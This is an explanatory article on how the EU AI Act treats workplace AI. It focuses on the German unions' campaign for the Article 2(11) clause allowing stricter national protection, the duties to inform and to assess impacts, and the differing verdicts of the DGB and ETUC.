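The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaches can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its global turnover. More than a year later, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, a trade press article, complained that vendors were still selling emotion recognition for workplaces. The sale of a product does not prove a breach, because it may be legal to use on customers but not on staff.

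Some authorities have begun to act. MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" in a warning that extended to customer service. In September 2026 the Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices. Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected. The agency enforces four other bans besides the one on emotion recognition, so its choice of sector does not prove that inspectors were looking for software that analyses agents' voices.

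The Digital Omnibus has since added bans on AI-generated sexual content made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. These have been in force since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the new bans. The guidelines remain the Commission's guidance on emotion recognition at work.

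## The clause allowing stricter national protection, and the unions' verdict on the Act

A German works council can normally refuse software that scores call-centre agents, even if the provider has tested and documented it perfectly. The unions feared the AI Act would weaken this power. A software company might argue that such a refusal obstructs a product that EU law allows on the market. The DGB therefore asked for an opening clause, a provision that leaves room for national rules and collective agreements.

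### Why co-determination seemed at risk

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Such laws often prevent member states from adding stricter requirements, since manufacturers would otherwise have to adapt their products to each country.

ETUC (2022) was concerned by the draft's first recital, part of the introduction that explains the law's aims. One aim was to stop member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI unless the Act explicitly allowed it. ETUC could have accepted a law that only governed how products reach the market. But restrictions on use include safety rules that limit AI in a warehouse and works council vetoes, and ETUC feared that such national rules could violate EU law.

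There is a good argument that the Act could not have displaced co-determination even without an explicit clause, because Article 114 does not permit the EU to harmonise rules on the rights and interests of employees. The DGB itself pointed out in 2021 that rules on labour law would need a different legal basis. But an employer and a works council in dispute might have waited years for the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point, and some councils might have given way sooner. An explicit clause would spare them that risk. UNI Europa had also wanted co-determination protected from EU law.

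### From the DGB's proposal to Article 2(11)

In November 2021 the DGB proposed a clause for AI modelled on Article 88 of the GDPR, which allows member states to set more specific rules on employees' data by law or collective agreement. The clause was to cover collective agreements, which unions conclude with employers or their associations, and works agreements, which a works council concludes with management. The DGB's *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2022) added agreements with staff councils in the public service, where ver.di has many members.

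Under the clause the DGB wanted, agreements would cover workplace impact assessments, testing, the continuous evaluation of learning systems and ways for people to intervene. Employees' representatives would have access to the documentation of high-risk systems. The DGB wanted to place the clause among the duties of providers and users of high-risk systems, so it might not have applied to other AI.

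The German government supported the idea. In a statement of 8 November 2022, which the DGB quoted the following January, it said that specific national rules must be possible to safeguard workers' fundamental rights, health and safety. But the Council agreed its position in December without the clause, and Germany recorded only that it saw room for improvement in some respects. The DGB urged the government to make the clause central to the trilogue. It also wanted the protection of labour law written into the articles of the Act, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

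Parliament included a clause allowing stricter national protection in its June 2023 position, as Article 2(5c). The DGB said this met one of its central demands. In its October 2023 trilogue proposal, the DGB expressly backed Parliament's wording and added that national rules must never provide less protection than the GDPR or the AI Act.

The negotiators kept Parliament's clause almost unchanged, and it is now Article 2(11). The English text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, does not prevent the EU or member states from "maintaining or introducing" laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

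The sequence of events does not prove that the DGB brought this about. UNI Europa and ETUC had pressed for similar protection, and the wording follows a formula that has long been standard in EU labour law. The Working Time Directive, for example, lets states apply laws and collective agreements that protect workers' health and safety better than the directive does.

The clause is in one respect broader than the DGB had proposed. It is in Article 2, which defines the scope of the whole Act, so it applies to any AI an employer uses. Germany could regulate shift-planning software even if its provider had successfully claimed an exemption from high-risk status.

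### How the clause differs from Article 88 of the GDPR

| | Article 88 of the GDPR | Article 2(11) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Employers' processing of employees' data | Employers' use of AI |
| Test for national rules | They must be "more specific" | They must be more favourable to workers |
| Required content | Safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights | None listed |
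| Notice to the Commission | Required | Not mentioned |

Article 88 has proved an unreliable basis for German law. In case C-34/21, a staff council for teachers in Hesse objected to live-streamed lessons during the pandemic because the education ministry had not required the teachers' consent. The ministry relied on a state provision that let employers process employees' data when necessary for the employment relationship.

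The Court of Justice ruled in March 2023 that a national rule is not "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. It must also contain particular safeguards for employees. Courts must disregard a rule that fails this test unless it has another basis in the GDPR. The ruling cast doubt on a provision in Germany's federal data protection act that is almost identical to the one the court examined.

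Under Article 2(11), Germany would not have to pass that test, but it would have to show that its rule benefits workers. A law requiring the works council's consent to every AI system would easily qualify. A law that made employers keep the logs of a performance-rating program for three years, instead of the Act's minimum of six months, is harder to judge. Keeping the logs longer would make it easier for an employee to prove discrimination, but it would also give the employer a longer record of everyone's performance.

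The DGB had asked for a clause that named works agreements but did not quite get one. The German version it quoted in 2023 and 2024 referred to *Tarifverträge*, which only unions can conclude on the employees' side. By March 2026 the DGB was using a broader term, *Kollektivvereinbarungen*. The wording should make little difference to works councils, because their agreements are binding under the Works Constitution Act, a national law that Article 2(11) allows Germany to keep.

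### New powers or old ones

It is debatable whether Article 2(11) gives member states powers they would otherwise lack or only confirms those they already have. At a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024, Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy, described the Act as comprehensive harmonisation that permits further national measures only where it expressly provides for them (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). He gave employers' use of AI as one example of where it does. On this view, Germany could not pass a stricter law on AI at work without the clause.

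The words "does not preclude" suggest instead that the power already exists. So does the limit on Article 114, because an EU law that cannot regulate employees' rights can hardly stop states from regulating them. Groß gave this view some support at the same hearing when he added that states may in principle regulate the use of AI further, provided they do not interfere with its sale.

The dispute could matter to the self-employed people ver.di also organises. If Germany's power to set stricter rules comes from the clause, Germany can use it only to protect workers, and a freelance translator who gets assignments through an algorithm may not count as one. If the clause merely confirms a general power to regulate the use of AI, Germany could protect the translator as well.

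States have less freedom to regulate the product. The European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024), written for the same hearing, advised that new national rules should focus on use and set no requirements that a system must meet before it reaches the market. This distinction separates the union demands that Germany could still meet alone from those that only the EU could meet.

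| Union demand | Could Germany introduce it on the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Co-determination over the whole process of introducing AI | Yes, because it binds the employer |
| An impact assessment by every employer | Yes, for the same reason |
| An outside check of all personnel software before sale | No, because it is a product requirement |

A legislator might try to get round the last answer by forbidding employers to use personnel software that no outside body has checked. Formally that would regulate only use, but hardly anyone in Germany would then buy unchecked software. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled on a comparable Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers. It held that the ban obstructed trade in trailers designed for motorcycles, even though anyone could sell them, but that road safety justified it. Germany would probably face a similar argument over whether protecting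 workers justified the obstacle to trade.

### Information without consultation

The clause matters so much to the unions partly because the Act itself requires little of employers. Parliament had wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, with the aim of reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at work. Under Article 26(7) of the final Act, they only have to inform the representatives and the affected workers. They can do this with a notice, whereas consultation would have required them to listen to objections and respond.

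The DGB hardly treated this as a defeat. Its assessment of Parliament's text in June 2023 had mentioned only the duty to inform, and in May 2024 it expected the final provision to add no information rights for German works councils and staff councils, which already had stronger ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that existing duties to consult also remain in force.

Workers without a works council have more to gain, because their employer must tell them that a high-risk system will be used on them. They still have no say in the decision, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duty to inform them along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

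The DGB's other complaint was that the duty covers only high-risk systems, so employers would not have to announce much of the AI they use. The gap may be smaller than the DGB feared. The BDA, the national confederation of German employers' associations, lists decisions on training, promotion and transfers among the high-risk uses in its guide to the Act (BDA 2026). Employers who follow that guide would have to tell staff about a good deal of personnel software, though not about a chatbot that drafts letters.

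The Act also gives individuals some rights that the draft lacked. People can complain to an authority and ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that affect them. The DGB had demanded rights to information and complaint in 2021. It had also criticised the lack of a right to claim damages or to stop unlawful use, and the May 2024 assessment lists neither among the new rights.

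### Impact assessments for some employers

The unions came closer to their goal on impact assessments, but mainly for the public sector. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Parliament had wanted the duty to cover deployers of high-risk systems in general, involve workers' and employers' organisations, and oblige deployers to reduce any harm. The final Act limits the duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

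This affects ver.di's members unevenly. A municipal hospital that buys software to rank applicants for nursing jobs must carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software to rank applicants for cashier jobs does not have to, although the applicants face the same risk of discrimination. An insurer must assess the AI that prices its health policies, but not the AI that evaluates its clerks.

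Private employers may still have to examine the risks to personal data under Article 35 of the GDPR. The DGB considered neither this nor an assessment limited to fundamental rights sufficient. In September 2022 it had called for a "change impact assessment" that would also cover job losses, training needs and changes in workload. Workloads can change even if a system treats everyone fairly, for example when it leaves clerks with only the difficult cases.

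### Two verdicts on the Act

In May 2024 the DGB welcomed the compromise as a broadly appropriate framework and said that, despite weaknesses in the detail, Europe was setting ethical standards for the world. It called the opening clause the most important of its demands to have succeeded. ver.di has issued no comparable verdict of its own, though as a member union it backs the DGB's more critical statement of March 2026.

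Oliver Suchy, who represented the DGB at the hearing of 15 May 2024, thought the German legislature needed to use the clause. He preferred to speak of "necessities" where the committee spoke of leeway. He wanted compulsory impact assessments in companies, a separate law on employees' data, and co-determination that begins before an employer introduces a system and continues as the system learns. Some companies already worked this way, he said, but he wanted good practice made binding because guidelines and a few model firms would not reach most companies.

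ETUC judged the Act much more harshly. In December 2022, before Parliament had added the opening clause to the draft, it declared the Act unsuitable for regulating AI at work and called for a separate directive based on Article 153 of the treaty, which covers working conditions and the consultation of workers. The clause would not have met ETUC's main objection, because it allows governments to protect workers but does not require them to. It helps unions in a country with strong works councils and a sympathetic government far more than unions elsewhere.

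A directive would oblige every member state to meet a minimum standard. ETUC wanted it to cover all algorithmic systems that process workers' data or affect their employment, whether or not they count as AI. This would avoid arguments about whether a simple program that ranks employees by sales figures is intelligent enough. Employers would have to:

- assess a system's effects together with workers' representatives, before introducing it and regularly afterwards;
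- explain which data it uses, who has access to them and how it changes the demands of each job;
- pay for outside experts chosen by the workers' side;
- leave decisions about employment to people, and protect those who depart from the software's recommendation.

ETUC also wanted to forbid algorithmic monitoring unless the employer could prove a legitimate interest and had reached a collective agreement. This demand goes well beyond the AI Act.

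The DGB saw no contradiction between the two approaches and had itself suggested a directive in September 2022 as an alternative to the opening clause. Even a directive could not easily spread the German model, because Article 153 requires the Council to agree unanimously to rules on co-determination. Rules on informing and consulting workers need only a qualified majority.

In December 2025 Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. Earlier that month the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, which it planned to propose in late 2026. Algorithmic management was among the possible subjects, but the consultation did not commit the Commission to the binding rights ETUC wanted.

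### Germany's unused opportunity

Almost two years after the hearing, the DGB was still waiting for Germany to use the clause. In its statement of 12 March 2026, it asked for national rules under Article 2(11) to replace the risk test in Article 6(3). Germany would then decide how strictly employers must handle different high-risk systems. The EU has since kept the risk test, but Germany could still introduce such rules for employers alongside it.

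In October 2024 two federal ministries drafted a law on employees' data that included rules on profiling, but the effort failed when the governing coalition collapsed a month later. The bill to implement the AI Act mainly concerns supervisory authorities and support for innovation. It does not create the legal framework for good work with AI that the DGB had called for.

Businesses had reasons to welcome this restraint. At the 2024 hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel, speaking for the German start-up association, saw little need for national legislation and warned of a patchwork of rules. She said most founders aim at the European market from the start. Robert Kilian of the German AI companies' association cited data protection, where founders had told him the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were more demanding than those in Munich.

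These objections are stronger against national product rules than against rules for employers. A start-up can sell the same scheduling program in France and Germany even if German employers must first negotiate with their works councils. It may have to let customers switch off individual performance scores, but German customers often need that already. The burden on employers is more serious, especially for small firms with no legal department, which would have to assess every new program.

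Without a new law, ver.di has to rely on agreements. In 2021 it signed a collective agreement with the federal government to protect public employees whose work changes through digitalisation. It also advises works councils that negotiate their own rules, as at Deutsche Telekom. Agreements can cover matters that product law leaves open, for example by ruling out dismissals based on a program's scores, guaranteeing paid training, or requiring a new review whenever an update adds a function.

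The Court of Justice held in December 2024 that works agreements on employees' data must satisfy the GDPR's general requirements and that national courts may review them in full. The limited coverage of workplace agreements is a greater problem. Employees in a company without a works council have no works agreement to protect them, and a collective agreement normally binds only employers that signed it or belong to the association that did. A shop assistant who is notified that software will rate their work may therefore be covered by neither.
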